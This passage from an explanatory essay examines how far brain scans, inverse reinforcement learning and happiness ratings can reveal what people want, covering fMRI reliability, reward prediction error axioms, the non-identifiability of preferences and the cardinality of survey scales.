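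Ana would play the game only 27% of the time on evenings without a notification, so observing those evenings would show the economist that notifications matter. But her choices would be the same if the notification raised her pleasure from the game from 4 to 6 and her wanting stayed in line with that pleasure. To tell these cases apart, someone has to measure how much she enjoys the game while she plays it, and then fit one function to her choices and another to her enjoyment. This would still not settle which function represents what Ana values.

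In the extreme case, rats without dopamine never ate or drank voluntarily. They still licked their paws when sugar touched their tongues, which is taken as a sign of liking, but a utility function fitted to their behaviour would give sugar no value.

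## How reliable the measurements are

Sambuco and Versace inferred liking from vmPFC activity, a step neuroscientists call reverse inference. Earlier studies had shown that the vmPFC tends to be active when people feel pleasure, but it may also be active when they don't.

### From an active region to a feeling

In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), the psychologist Russell Poldrack analysed the problem with Bayes' rule:

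P(reward | active) = P(active | reward) × P(reward) / P(active)

The probability that someone feels rewarded, given that a brain region is active, depends partly on how often people feel rewarded overall. Suppose that people feel rewarded in 30 of every 100 trials, and that the striatum is active in 70% of those trials and in 20% of the others. That makes 21 active trials with a feeling of reward and 14 without, so inferring reward from activity is right 60% of the time. If people feel rewarded in only 10 of every 100 trials and the striatum is active at the same rates, there are 7 active trials with a feeling of reward and 18 without, so the inference is right 28% of the time.

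Poldrack used a database of published scans to estimate how strongly activity in Broca's area, a region known for its role in language, indicates that a task involves language. If a task is equally likely to involve language or not, activity in the area raises the probability that it does from 50% to only 69%, because many other tasks activate the area too.

Testing a decoder on new people partly solves this problem. The test measures how often the decoder gives a positive result with and without the feeling, so researchers don't have to guess how selective the pattern is. In the 18 later studies, Wager's pain decoder gave a positive result 73% of the time with pain and 8% of the time without it. But such rates apply only to the kinds of experience in the test. For example, Speer and colleagues' reward decoder also gave positive scores to unpleasant faces. The share of positive results that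 are wrong also depends on how common the feeling is. If 10 of every 100 people scanned are in pain, the pain decoder will give a positive result for about 7 of them and about 7 of the other 90, so about half of its positive results will be wrong.

### Seventy analyses of one gambling experiment

Researchers can also disagree about whether a region was active at all. Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, gave 70 teams the same brain scans of 108 people. During the scans, people had accepted or rejected gambles with an equal chance of winning one amount or losing another. The possible gains ranged up to twice the largest loss for half of the people, and covered the same range as the losses for the other half.

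Each team analysed the data in its usual way and answered yes or no to nine hypotheses. The table shows the percentage of teams that answered yes.

| Hypothesis | Group with larger gains | Group with equal ranges |
|---|---|---|
| vmPFC activity rises with the possible gain | 37% | 21% |
| Ventral striatum activity rises with the possible gain | 23% | 33% |
| vmPFC activity falls as the possible loss grows | 84% | 33% |
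| Amygdala activity rises with the possible loss | 6% | 6% |

Again, 6% of teams said yes to the ninth hypothesis, that the amygdala responded more to losses in the group with equal ranges. The teams therefore mostly agreed about the amygdala but disagreed about the vmPFC and the ventral striatum, the two regions researchers most often connect with value.

No two teams analysed the data in exactly the same way. Among other things, they differed in their software and in how much they blurred the images to reduce noise, and teams with smoother images found more effects. Many teams that disagreed had produced similar maps of brain activity. A yes-or-no answer exaggerates small differences, because a result just above the threshold for significance counts as a yes and one just below it counts as a no.

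Combining the teams' maps gave a clearer consensus about which areas were active. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* develops methods for combining such maps, using those from 55 of the teams and assuming that every team's method was valid. Pooling can average out the peculiarities of each analysis, but not errors in the scans, because every team used the same scans.

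These results suggest that published studies may report positive findings a little too often. Of the studies that Bartra and colleagues pooled, 56% reported that activity somewhere in the vmPFC rose with value, even though the median sample was 17 people. Here each group had about 54 people, yet a smaller share of teams found a rise with gains. The comparison is rough because the pooled studies used many different tasks, but this kind of gap would appear if researchers tried several reasonable analyses and published the one that found an effect.

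### Scanning the same people twice

If Ana's striatum responds more strongly than Ben's to winning money, the difference may not last until their next scan. Researchers measure test-retest reliability with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is roughly

ICC = L / (L + S),

where L is the variance due to lasting differences between people and S is the variance due to changes from one session to the next. If L is 4 and S is 6, the ICC is 0.4.

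In *What Is the Test-Retest Reliability of Common Task-Functional MRI Measures?*, Elliott, Knodt and colleagues (2020) pooled 77 experiments that had reported all their reliability figures and found an average ICC of 0.397. Another 13 experiments had reported only their higher figures, which averaged 0.705. With an ICC of 0.397, if Ana scores higher than Ben in one session, she has about a 63% chance of doing so in the next, compared with 50% if the scores were random. Her chance would be about 86% with an ICC of 0.9, the level usually recommended for interpreting one person's score.

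Reliability was lower in deep regions than in the cortex, which is a problem for measures of the ventral striatum. The vmPFC and orbitofrontal cortex lie just above air-filled sinuses, which distort the magnetic field and can weaken the signal.

Elliott and colleagues also analysed newer scans of 45 Americans and 20 New Zealanders, who had repeated a set of tasks after two to five months. Both sets included a game played for money, designed to activate the ventral striatum. Across the 11 tasks, the ICC for each task's target region ranged from 0.067 to 0.485, and it was below 0.4 for the Americans' gambling game. Measures of brain structure from the same sessions, such as average cortical thickness, had ICCs above 0.9, so the scanners did not cause the low reliability.

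The tasks did activate the expected regions in the group as a whole. An effect can be obvious in a group and still be useless for comparing its members, because a task that affects everyone similarly leaves little difference between people to measure. Subtraction makes this worse. A response to winning is usually the signal after wins minus the signal after losses. If each signal has a reliability of 0.8 and the two have a correlation of 0.7 across people, then (given equal variances) the reliability of the difference is

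(0.8 − 0.7) / (1 − 0.7) = 0.33.

Most of what is stable about each person appears in both signals, so it cancels out, while the errors remain.

Later work on reward tasks has mostly found the same weakness. *Reliability and Stability Challenges in ABCD Task fMRI Data* examined a large American study of children whose tasks included a game for money. In the regions that the tasks usually activate, average reliability was below 0.1, both within a session and over two years. Other researchers analysed data from a similar game in 240 ways, using three samples totalling 260 people. The best analysis gave a median ICC of only 0.43 to 0.55, and the settings that improved reliability made the signal harder to interpret. Reliability also matters outside the laboratory, because researchers have looked for brain responses to food and money that could predict overeating and weight gain (Yokum, 2021).

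Philip Kragel, Tor Wager and others replied in *fMRI can be highly reliable, but it depends on what you measure* (2021), reporting short-term ICCs above 0.75 for patterns across many voxels. Their evidence included eight studies of pain and one of emotional pictures with more than 300 people. Combining voxels helps because random errors in different places partly cancel out. They also argued that some uses of fMRI, such as detecting a change within one person, do not require stable differences between people.

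Both sides can be right. Elliott and colleagues' low figures come from averages over single regions, which are still common in research on value, and they themselves suggested combining voxels. Kragel's high figures are for short intervals and strong stimuli, and do not show that a pattern for the value of snacks would remain stable for months. Low reliability also isn't unique to scans, since the forgetting factor in happiness equations had a test-retest correlation of only about 0.2 over two weeks.

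### Linking brains to differences between people

A researcher might want to know whether people with a stronger striatal response to reward are happier or more impulsive. Unreliable measurements hide such links. On average,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other).

If the true correlation between a scan measure and happiness were 0.3, the scan measure had an ICC of 0.397 and happiness were measured perfectly, the observed correlation would be 0.3 × √0.397, or about 0.19. A researcher would need more than 214 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it, compared with about 85 if the scan were perfectly reliable.

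The true correlations between brain measurements and people's traits are probably much smaller than 0.3. *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues, 2022) used data from about 50,000 people to relate brain structure and activity to traits such as cognitive ability and mental health. In the main sample of 3,928 children, the median correlation was 0.01, and only the strongest 1% exceeded 0.06. The largest correlation that held up in new data was 0.16, which accounts for less than 3% of the variation between people.

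Small studies cannot measure links this weak. With 25 people, a typical number for a brain-scanning study, the 99% margin of error was ±0.52, so a true correlation of 0.06 could appear as anything from −0.46 to 0.58. A correlation in a sample of that size must be at least 0.4 to be statistically significant, so a study that detects a true correlation of 0.1 will make it look at least four times as large. In samples of fewer than 500 people, only about 5% of significant links were significant again in a second sample of the same size. Detecting correlations of 0.06 reliably would take about 2,200 people, or 9,500 after correcting for the number of links tested.

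Better scans would help only a little, since measurements of cortical thickness are already very reliable and their correlations with behaviour are also tiny. Combining many brain features works better, and raised the highest correlation in new data to 0.39. A reply, *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes* (Spisak, Bingel and Wager, 2023), argues that such combined models do not always need thousands of people. Neither side studied preferences or momentary happiness, so the exact numbers may differ for those.

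A model of what Ana wants avoids much of this problem because it compares her responses to different options. Her anatomy and blood vessels are the same whether she looks at crisps or chocolate, and researchers can scan her more often instead of recruiting more people. Marek and colleagues note that studies within one person, and experiments that cause a change, often have larger effects and more reliable measurements. However, researchers in the snack experiment tested the models on scans from the same session as the scans used to fit them, so the results could not show whether the same weights would predict Ana's choices a month later.

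### Blood flow and oxygen use

Even a stable BOLD signal can mislead researchers about neural activity. *From ‘blobs’ to mental states* (Gomez-Lavin, 2024) reviews arguments that the signal can reflect several kinds of activity at once, including some neurons exciting others while different neurons inhibit them.

The usual interpretation assumes that blood flow responds generously. When neurons work harder they use more oxygen, but the extra blood brings more than they need, so the blood ends up richer in oxygen and the BOLD signal rises. The amount of oxygen that tissue uses is

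oxygen use = blood flow × oxygen content of arterial blood × fraction extracted.

If blood flow rises by less than oxygen use, the tissue must extract a larger fraction of the blood's oxygen. The blood then contains less oxygen, and the BOLD signal can fall even though the neurons are more active. The table shows an example of each case from *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex* (Epp, Castrillón and colleagues, 2025). The first row gives averages from areas where the signal rose during mental arithmetic, and the second gives a prediction from a standard model of blood flow.

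| | Blood flow | Oxygen use | Fraction extracted | BOLD signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow rises more than oxygen use | +6.5% | +3.1% | −3% | +0.37% |
| Flow rises less than oxygen use | +5% | +23% | +17% | −1.3% |

Epp and colleagues used several kinds of MRI to estimate blood flow and oxygen use in 40 people. In about 40% of the voxels where the BOLD signal changed significantly, oxygen use appeared to change in the opposite direction. During arithmetic, this was true of 31% of the voxels where the signal rose and 66% of those where it fell. Voxels with a strong BOLD response were as likely to show the mismatch as those with a weak one. The figure was also 40% in a second experiment with 10 people.

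The main objection is that the estimates of oxygen use are very noisy. If the error in an estimate is typically four times the size of the true change, the estimate will have the wrong sign 40% of the time. *Opposing BOLD signals and oxygen metabolism largely arise from statistical uncertainty* (Goltermann and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed data from 38 of the 40 people and classified a voxel only if its change in oxygen use was statistically significant across the group.

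| BOLD signal during arithmetic | Oxygen use changed in the same direction | Oxygen use changed in the opposite direction | No significant change in oxygen use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose | 26.0% | 0.4% | 73.6% |
| Fell | 1.7% | 14.6% | 83.7% |

The reanalysis largely removes the mismatch between BOLD and oxygen use for rises in the BOLD signal, but not for falls. One reviewer pointed out that a non-significant change in oxygen use does not show that the two measures agree. Oxygen use might really have stayed the same in some of those voxels, which would also be a problem for the usual interpretation of BOLD. Another reviewer asked whether the reanalysis used a noisier calculation of oxygen use than Epp and colleagues did.

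Independent evidence also suggests that falls in the BOLD signal are the bigger problem. *Task-evoked deactivations* (2026) used a radioactive tracer to measure the brain's use of glucose, its main fuel. During a demanding card-sorting task, glucose use rose in some regions where the BOLD signal stayed the same or fell, including the posterior cingulate cortex.

This matters for value signals because the vmPFC overlaps with the default mode network, a group of regions whose BOLD signal usually falls during demanding tasks. When researchers report that vmPFC activity rises with value, the signal may be below its resting level for every option and just fall less for the better ones. If falls in the signal don't reliably reflect reduced neural activity, researchers can't assume that the better options evoke more activity. A decoder could still predict choices from the signal if it varied consistently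 with value, but researchers couldn't safely describe it as the amount of neural activity devoted to value. Epp and colleagues studied arithmetic and memory in the cortex, so their results don't show whether the same problem affects the ventral striatum or decisions about rewards.

Arousal complicates the signal further. The Simons Foundation's *Deciphering the Link Between Neural Activity and Blood Flow in the Brain* (2026) describes a mouse study in which blood flow reflected the balance between two groups of neurons, one more active during arousal and the other less active. Matteo Carandini, one of the researchers, told The Transmitter that the findings make BOLD signals harder to interpret. If the same is true in people, an exciting option could change blood flow in a region that does not represent its value.

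### Which faults more data would cure

Suppose that the signal when Ana looks at an option is

signal = g·V + a·A + e,

where V is the option's value to her and g is how strongly her blood flow responds to it. A is how much the option arouses her, a is the effect of that arousal on the signal, and e is random error. If she looks at the option n times, averaging divides the typical size of e by √n.

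Repeating the measurements many times could greatly improve predictions of Ana's choices. Webb and colleagues estimated that, after people had spent about an hour looking at 20 goods, measurement error was 4.7 times the noise in choosing. Reducing the error to the size of that noise would take about 22 (4.7²) times as many viewings, or about 22 hours in the scanner. A few dedicated volunteers could do this, but it works only if the errors are random and Ana does not get bored with the pictures.

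Repeated scans can also make comparisons between people more reliable. With L = 4 and S = 6, averaging four sessions reduces S to 1.5 and raises the ICC from 0.4 to 0.73. Reaching 0.9 would take 14 sessions. Larger samples would make estimates of the links between brain and behaviour more accurate, but would not strengthen the links themselves.

More scans of the same kind would not separate value from arousal, because the arousal term a·A does not shrink with averaging. Researchers would need experiments that include exciting things people don't want and dull things they do want. Similarly, to make reverse inference more reliable, they need to test a brain pattern on experiences that might be mistaken for the one it is supposed to detect. More scans would reduce disagreements between analysts if these came only from noisy results close to the threshold, but not if they came from different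 methods. Researchers can address differences in method by choosing an analysis in advance or by reporting the results of many analyses.

Averaging does not remove g either, so Ana's and Ben's signals would still not be comparable. A difference that comes only from their blood vessels is stable, so it could even have a high ICC across repeated scans. Measuring blood flow and oxygen use directly might correct for this, but estimates of oxygen use are currently noisier than the BOLD signal they would correct.

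## What brain data could identify in principle

If a scanner could record every neuron in Ana's brain without error for as long as researchers liked, noise and the indirect link through blood flow would no longer be problems. Researchers would still have to infer from the recordings what Ana wants or how she feels. Economists and AI researchers have worked out what they could learn from perfect data and where they would need an assumption that no data can supply.

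### When a signal can be a reward prediction error

To find prediction errors in the brain, researchers usually assume how rewarding each outcome is and how people form expectations. They then calculate the error on every trial and look for activity that correlates with it. Caplin and Dean (2008) point out in *Axiomatic Neuroeconomics* that if no activity matches, the assumptions may be wrong rather than the theory, and that any activity that does match may be tracking something else. When they simulated one published experiment, the prediction errors were almost identical to the rewards, so a region that tracked only rewards would have seemed to track prediction errors.

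Their alternative leaves reward and expectation unknown. A person holds a lottery p, such as a 50% chance of winning $5 and otherwise losing $5, and then receives a prize z from it. The researcher records the signal for every combination and asks whether there is any way to assign rewards r so that

signal(z, p) = E(r(z), r(p)),

where E rises with the reward received, falls with the reward expected and has the same value whenever the two are equal. If such an assignment exists, the signal must obey three axioms. Under coherent prize dominance, if a win gives a higher signal than a loss with one lottery, it does so with every lottery in which both can happen. Under coherent lottery dominance, if a win gives a higher signal with one lottery than with another, so does a loss. Under no surprise equivalence, every prize that the person was certain to get gives the same signal. When there are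 only two prizes, the converse also holds, so any signal that obeys the axioms could be a prediction error.

The table shows three invented signals for a person who wins or loses $5.

| Signal | Result | 0% chance of winning | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Win | – | 7.5 | 6 | 4.5 | 3 |
| | Lose | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 | – |
| Surprise | Win | – | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
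| | Lose | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | – |
| Reward | Win | – | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| | Lose | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | – |

The prediction error satisfies all three axioms. The surprise signal violates the axiom of coherent prize dominance, because a win gives the higher signal when the chance of winning is 25%, but a loss gives the higher signal when that chance is 75%. The reward signal violates the axiom of no surprise equivalence, because a guaranteed win gives 6 and a guaranteed loss gives 2. None of these results depends on how much the person values $5.

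In *Testing the reward prediction error hypothesis with an axiomatic model* (2010), Robb Rutledge, Mark Dean, Andrew Caplin and Paul Glimcher used these prizes and lotteries in an fMRI experiment. Activity in the striatum, medial prefrontal cortex, amygdala and posterior cingulate cortex satisfied the axioms. Activity in the anterior insula did not, so no reward prediction error theory can explain it, whatever values the prizes have. The researchers suggested that the insula responds to how much an outcome stands out. This fits the pooled studies, where the insula responded to both rewards and penalties. Roy and colleagues later applied axiomatic tests to pain and found prediction errors in the periaqueductal gray, a midbrain region that helps control pain.

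A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because no surprise equivalence requires two readings to be equal and noisy data make a difference harder to detect. The sample was also small. *Dopamine and Reward Prediction Error* (Caplin, 2010) describes a version with 14 people, two of whom moved too much, in which the researchers treated all the data as if they came from one person. Caplin adds that the accumbens result may combine two signals that differ in timing and size.

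Electrodes can detect such a mixture because they follow activity much faster than fMRI does. Stenner, Rutledge and colleagues (2015), in *No unified reward prediction error in local field potentials*, recorded from the nucleus accumbens of epilepsy patients who were accepting or rejecting gambles. In all five patients with usable recordings, activity after the result correlated with the prediction error, but whether the patient had won or lost explained it better. Three patients had signals for the gamble's expected value, but these came before the result and took a different form in each patient. A slow measurement could add the signals for outcome and expected value and pass the axioms even if no neurons calculated the difference between the two. Five patients are too few to settle the matter, and the electrodes picked up the combined activity of many cells rather than dopamine itself.

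Even a perfect test result does not determine the scale of reward. Suppose three prizes have rewards of 1, 2 and 4, and the signal equals the reward received minus the reward expected. Someone else could cube every reward, giving 1, 8 and 64, and say the signal equals the cube root of the reward received minus the cube root of the reward expected. Both descriptions always predict the same signal. But the step from the middle prize to the best is twice the step from the worst to the middle in the original numbers, and eight times that step in the cubed numbers.

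Caplin and Dean, in *The Neuroeconomic Theory of Learning*, point out that neuroscientists often take a larger dopamine response to mean a larger difference in reward. This also assumes that the signal depends only on the difference r(z) − r(p), an assumption that would rule out the cubes. Researchers can test it, but the three basic axioms do not imply it. Caplin also asks whether rewards recovered in this way are rewards in the ordinary sense. They are whatever makes the signal behave like a prediction error, and a person might want or enjoy the prizes in a different order.

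### Tea, coffee and the theorem about planners

The axioms show what researchers can learn from a brain signal when they know which theory they are testing. People's preferences are harder to identify, because researchers know neither the preferences nor how people turn them into choices. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) studies this problem for inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers a reward function from observed behaviour.

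They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns rewards into a policy π, which specifies what the person does in every situation:

p(R) = π.

All the person's biases and mistakes belong to the planner. Suppose that Ana chooses tea over coffee. At least three pairs of reward and planner fit:

| Description of Ana | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
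| Rational tea-lover | 1 | 0 | Take the drink with the higher reward |
| Anti-rational tea-hater | −1 | 0 | Take the drink with the lower reward |
| No preference | 0 | 0 | Take tea, whatever the rewards |

Watching Ana for longer doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows her whole policy, including what she would do in situations that never arise. Her policy is still compatible with every reward function, because for each one there is a planner that ignores it and produces exactly that policy.

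A robot that serves Ana cannot avoid the problem by being cautious. Suppose it must bring her a drink, and rewards range from −1 to 1. If it always brings tea, and she values tea at −1 and coffee at 1, she loses 2 points, the largest loss possible. If it tosses a coin, she loses 1 point on average when the values are this far apart, whichever drink she prefers. In general, for every policy there is some reward function under which the average loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

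Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out far-fetched pairs of planner and reward, such as an anti-rational Ana who hates tea. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any program for a pair that fits Ana's behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce her policy, because running the planner on the reward produces that policy. The far-fetched pairs need hardly anything more. For the pair with no preference, the program specifies the policy and sets all rewards to zero. A program for a rational Ana who values doing exactly what she does, mistakes included, is almost as short.

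A believable account of Ana is probably longer, because it has to separate her tastes from her mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, seemingly more so for chocolate than for wine. Ana's account would have to include the size of this effect for each product. Suppose that her policy takes a million bits to describe, a strange account takes 100 bits more, and a believable one takes 1,000 bits more. If each extra bit halves an explanation's probability before any evidence, the believable account starts out 2^900 times less likely than the strange one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that believable accounts are longer, but they do not prove it. They note that cultures differ in what they count as rational, and that people change their minds about it when someone argues with them.

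The account in which Ana hates tea is even closer in simplicity to the believable one. It reverses the sign of every reward and has the planner reverse it back, which adds only a few bits to any description. Simplicity therefore barely distinguishes what Ana wants from its exact opposite.

Critics have answered that Ana's tastes and way of thinking cause her behaviour, so the shortest description of that behaviour may already include them. The believable pair would then add little or no length. This is a good objection to the claim that the believable pair is much longer, but it doesn't show that the pair is clearly shorter, because the strange pairs would still be about as short. The descriptions of Ana and her opposite might differ by a few bits, but a difference that small can depend on the programming language.

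Another objection is that the argument would prove too much. Physicists explain the world by laws and starting conditions, and nobody concludes that the laws are unknowable because someone could instead propose a "law" that lists everything that happens. However, a physicist who only wants predictions can use any division that predicts correctly. Someone who wants to give Ana what she prefers needs the division that identifies her actual preferences, because the tea-lover and the tea-hater make the same choices but would be glad of different drinks.

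Later theorems about identifying rewards are more optimistic because they assume a planner. Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Łukasz Szpruch (2021) studied agents that choose better options more often but not always. They showed that observing such an agent in sufficiently different environments can identify its rewards up to a constant. The simplest case shows how much the assumption contributes. If Ana follows the usual formula for noisy choice,

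log(P(tea) / P(coffee)) = β · (R(tea) − R(coffee)),

where β measures how reliably she picks the better option. If she takes tea 73% of the time, the left side is about 1. With β = 1, tea is worth 1 unit more than coffee. With β = 0.5 it is worth 2 units more, and with β = −1 it is worth 1 unit less. An observer who knows β can read off the difference, but Ana's choices alone don't reveal β.

### Looking inside the brain

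The theorem concerns behaviour, and two people can behave identically for different reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker game. Alice has a very strong hand, which Bob can beat only if he holds the two remaining tens, but he has been playing with great confidence. She calls his bet. If she wants money, she has calculated from the cards that she will probably win. If she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him, she has judged from his confidence that he will probably win. Her action is the same in both cases, but her motive could be inferred from whether her decision process used the cards or Bob's behaviour.

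This works only if the observer knows what the parts of the program mean. The programs in the example have labels such as "cards" and "probability of winning", but neurons do not. Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong online whether a complete and perfect model of the brain would help, and guessed that it would not unless someone also had a function that turned the model into beliefs, preferences and biases.

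Suppose that a group of Ana's neurons always fires more for tea than for coffee, and that another circuit selects the drink with more firing. This fits two readings. Ana may love tea, with the neurons representing how much she wants each drink, or she may hate tea, with the neurons representing how much she dreads each drink and the circuit selecting the one she dreads most. Many philosophers and neuroscientists would call the second reading empty, because a signal that regularly draws someone towards a thing is what they mean by wanting it. That is a sensible way to choose between the readings, but it relies on a decision about what to call wanting, which doesn't come from the recording.

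Brain data become informative once researchers decide which brain activity carries preferences. For example, if offer value cells carry a monkey's preferences, then its bias towards the second of two juices is a mistake by the planner, because the bias arises after the brain has valued both juices.

Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative, because such assumptions define what counts as a person's real preference. People use them when they judge that a friend has made a mistake. One such assumption is that expressions of regret show what people really wanted. If Ana takes the tea and then says she wishes she had taken coffee, the tea was probably a mistake. But people also express regret out of politeness, or hide it from the person who gave them a present. Deciding when to believe them requires further assumptions.

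Researchers most clearly need a normative assumption when two well-understood brain processes disagree. Suppose a perfect scanner showed that the notification on Ana's phone raised her wanting but not her enjoyment. Researchers would still have to judge what matters to decide whether her reward function should contain the wanting, the enjoyment or her considered opinion of the game. Her brain may also contain no single reward function, in which case researchers would be constructing one rather than finding it.

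### A natural unit of utility

Choices between lotteries determine utility only up to its zero point and unit. In the book *Foundations of Neuroeconomic Analysis*, Glimcher proposed fixing both by defining subjective value as the average firing rate of particular groups of neurons. If tea produces 20 impulses per second and coffee 10, tea has twice the subjective value, and the numbers can't be arbitrarily rescaled. According to Petracca, Glimcher called the result "hard" utility.

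There is evidence that some neurons respond in proportion to utility, not just to the physical size of a reward. In *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility* (2014), Stauffer, Lak and Schultz let two monkeys choose between safe and risky amounts of reward, and used the choices to estimate a utility curve for each animal. Both monkeys liked risk when the amounts were small and avoided it when they were larger, so the curves grew steeper at first and then flattened. The curves also predicted what safe amounts the monkeys would accept in place of new gambles. The monkeys' dopamine neurons followed the curves, responding more to an unexpected extra drop of reward where the curve was steep than where it was flat.

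Two very different measurements thus agreed on the relative size of differences in utility. This supports the additional assumption that Caplin and Dean require, at least for these animals. It does not establish a unit of utility, because the utility curve estimated from choices would match the neural responses equally well if every utility were doubled.

The main problem with measuring value in impulses per second is that the relation between firing rate and value changes with context. Because of range adaptation, the same rate can stand for a small value in one setting and a large one in another. Divisive normalization also makes the rate depend on the other options. When the ranges changed in experiments with monkeys, their firing rates changed, but they still traded one juice for another at almost the same ratio. This is evidence against a reply Glimcher could make, that subjective value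 itself changes with the context.

Researchers also have to choose which neurons to count, since some fire more for better options and others fire less. Petracca notes that habitual choices and choices based on moral values may not involve the orbitofrontal cortex at all. If so, a unit based on that region would leave out part of what people want.

A deeper objection is that a precise scale for one quantity is not necessarily a scale for another. The height of mercury in a tube has a natural zero, and 20 millimetres is exactly twice 10, but the temperature is not necessarily twice as high. Firing rates have a zero and a unit because they are counts of impulses, but we need further evidence to show that value doubles when they do.

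In *(F)utility Exposed*, Roberto Fumagalli accuses Glimcher and others of searching in vain for "true" utility. He argues that attempts to measure utility in the brain face severe conceptual and evidential problems, and that even a successful measure could not directly guide judgments of welfare. The second claim can be assessed against three views of welfare. If welfare is pleasure, a signal that predicts choices may measure wanting instead. If it is getting what one would want after careful thought, the signal at the moment of choice may reflect a passing impulse. If it includes health or friendship regardless of what a person wants, no measure of wanting is enough. Fumagalli rules out only direct guidance, and a brain measure could still be useful evidence on each of these views once someone has shown how it relates to welfare.

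### Whether economists need brain data

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer reject the whole project. In *The Case for Mindless Economics*, first circulated in 2005, they argue that economic models make predictions about choices and none about the brain, so brain data can neither support nor refute them. An economist who says that Ana maximises utility means only that her choices are consistent enough for a utility function to summarise them. The model would be just as good if a scan showed that nothing in her brain resembled a utility function.

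Bernheim sets out the reasoning behind this scepticism. If two theories of how Ana's brain responds to prices imply different purchases, economists can test them with data on purchases. If they imply the same purchases, the difference between them doesn't matter for economics. Neuroeconomists compare their work to opening the black box of the firm, but Bernheim thinks the comparison fails. Firms are part of the subject matter of economics because people trade with one another inside them, whereas no trade takes place inside a mind. Economists have also studied production for a century without learning much engineering.

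Bernheim nevertheless thinks that Gul and Pesendorfer go too far. Their argument assumes that economists can obtain whatever choice data they need, but often they can't. For example, a government considering a new kind of tax has no record of how people respond to it. Two theories may fit all past purchases but predict different responses to the tax, and evidence about how people decide could favour one of them before anyone pays it.

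Bernheim describes several more specific uses. A brain measurement might become an ordinary explanatory variable, like income, and so reduce the part of behaviour that economists treat as noise. Knowledge of brain processes might also suggest which variables to include in a model or what shape an equation should have. For example, neuroscientists might work out how marketing affects attention and how attention affects purchases. Bernheim concedes that once economists know how marketing affects purchases, they can leave the steps in between out of their model, but he thinks neuroscience can still help them find that model.

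Caplin and Dean answer the objection differently, by writing theories that make predictions about both choices and brain activity. One version of their prediction-error theory adds the condition that people choose the lottery with the highest r, where r also has to explain the dopamine signal. The theory fails if people choose lotteries that don't rank highest according to that signal, so brain data can refute it. Gul and Pesendorfer could reply that the theory is no longer standard economics, but whether it counts as economics doesn't affect whether it is true.

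Gul and Pesendorfer's argument is strongest for predicting purchases and much weaker for finding out whether people are better off. They define economic welfare by what people choose, which avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem by assuming a rational planner. That assumption is normative, and an economist who rejects it, perhaps because of the notifications on Ana's phone, needs evidence other than choices.

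### Whether happiness ratings can be averaged

Another source of evidence is people's own ratings of how happy they are. Most research on happiness averages these ratings, which assumes that the step from 5 to 6 represents the same increase in happiness as the step from 7 to 8. Suppose that two people in one town rate their happiness at 5 and 6, and two in another at 2 and 8. The first town has the higher average rating, 5.5 against 5. But if actual happiness is the square of the rating, the first town has 25 and 36, with an average of 30.5, and the second has 4 and 64, with an average of 34. The second town is now happier on average, although no one's rating has changed and a higher rating still means more happiness.

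*The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) shows how general the problem is. Some comparisons hold under any increasing function of the scale. For example, ratings of 5 and 6 always have a higher average than ratings of 4 and 5. But surveys often offer only a few answers, such as "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy", and feelings can vary within each. If there is no limit to how happy a "very happy" person can be, a few ecstatic people in one group could outweigh any number of contented people in the other.

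Researchers often get around this by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve in each group. Bond and Lang show that this doesn't help unless the two curves have exactly the same spread. If happiness h has mean μ and standard deviation σ, then the average of e^(c·h) is

e^(cμ + c²σ²/2).

If one group has μ = 0.5 and σ = 1, and another has μ = 0.3 and σ = 1.2, the first has the higher mean. But with c = 1, the averages of e^h are e^1.00 and e^1.02, so the second group now has the higher average. A larger spread means more people at the top, where this function stretches the scale most. Bond and Lang reversed standard results in nine areas of happiness research, including the effects of marriage and children, using transformations they consider plausible.

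Defenders of ratings accept the mathematics but find it implausible that people use the numbers erratically. Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald (2022) used surveys that had followed tens of thousands of people in Germany, Britain and Australia for years. People who gave lower ratings to their job, partner or neighbourhood were more likely to leave it later. The relationship was close to a straight line, so a one-point drop predicted a similar increase in leaving across most of the scale. Such a regular pattern would be surprising if people used the numbers erratically.

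The straight line does not prove that ratings are proportional to feelings. Suppose happiness is the square of the rating, and the chance of leaving falls in proportion to the square root of happiness. The chance of leaving would then fall in a straight line as the rating rises, even though the rating is a distorted measure of happiness. Kaiser and Oswald's evidence shows that equal steps in ratings have similar consequences for behaviour. That may be enough for a government to predict behaviour, but not to add up happiness.

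The philosopher Michael Plant offers a reason to think that the steps are also equal in feeling. People who answer a survey want the researcher to understand them, and they have to guess how others will read an unexplained scale from 0 to 10. Equal steps are the most obvious interpretation, so people will tend to settle on it. Most people would likewise place a half-full glass at 5, not 3. This fits an earlier experiment by Oswald, in which people rated how tall they were on an unmarked scale and their ratings rose almost in a straight line with their measured height.

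Plant's argument makes equal steps a reasonable starting assumption, and anyone who proposes a strongly curved scale should explain why people would use one. But seeing one another's height helps people agree on a scale for it, and happiness is not visible in this way. Plant's defence also needs the separate assumption that feelings themselves come in comparable amounts.

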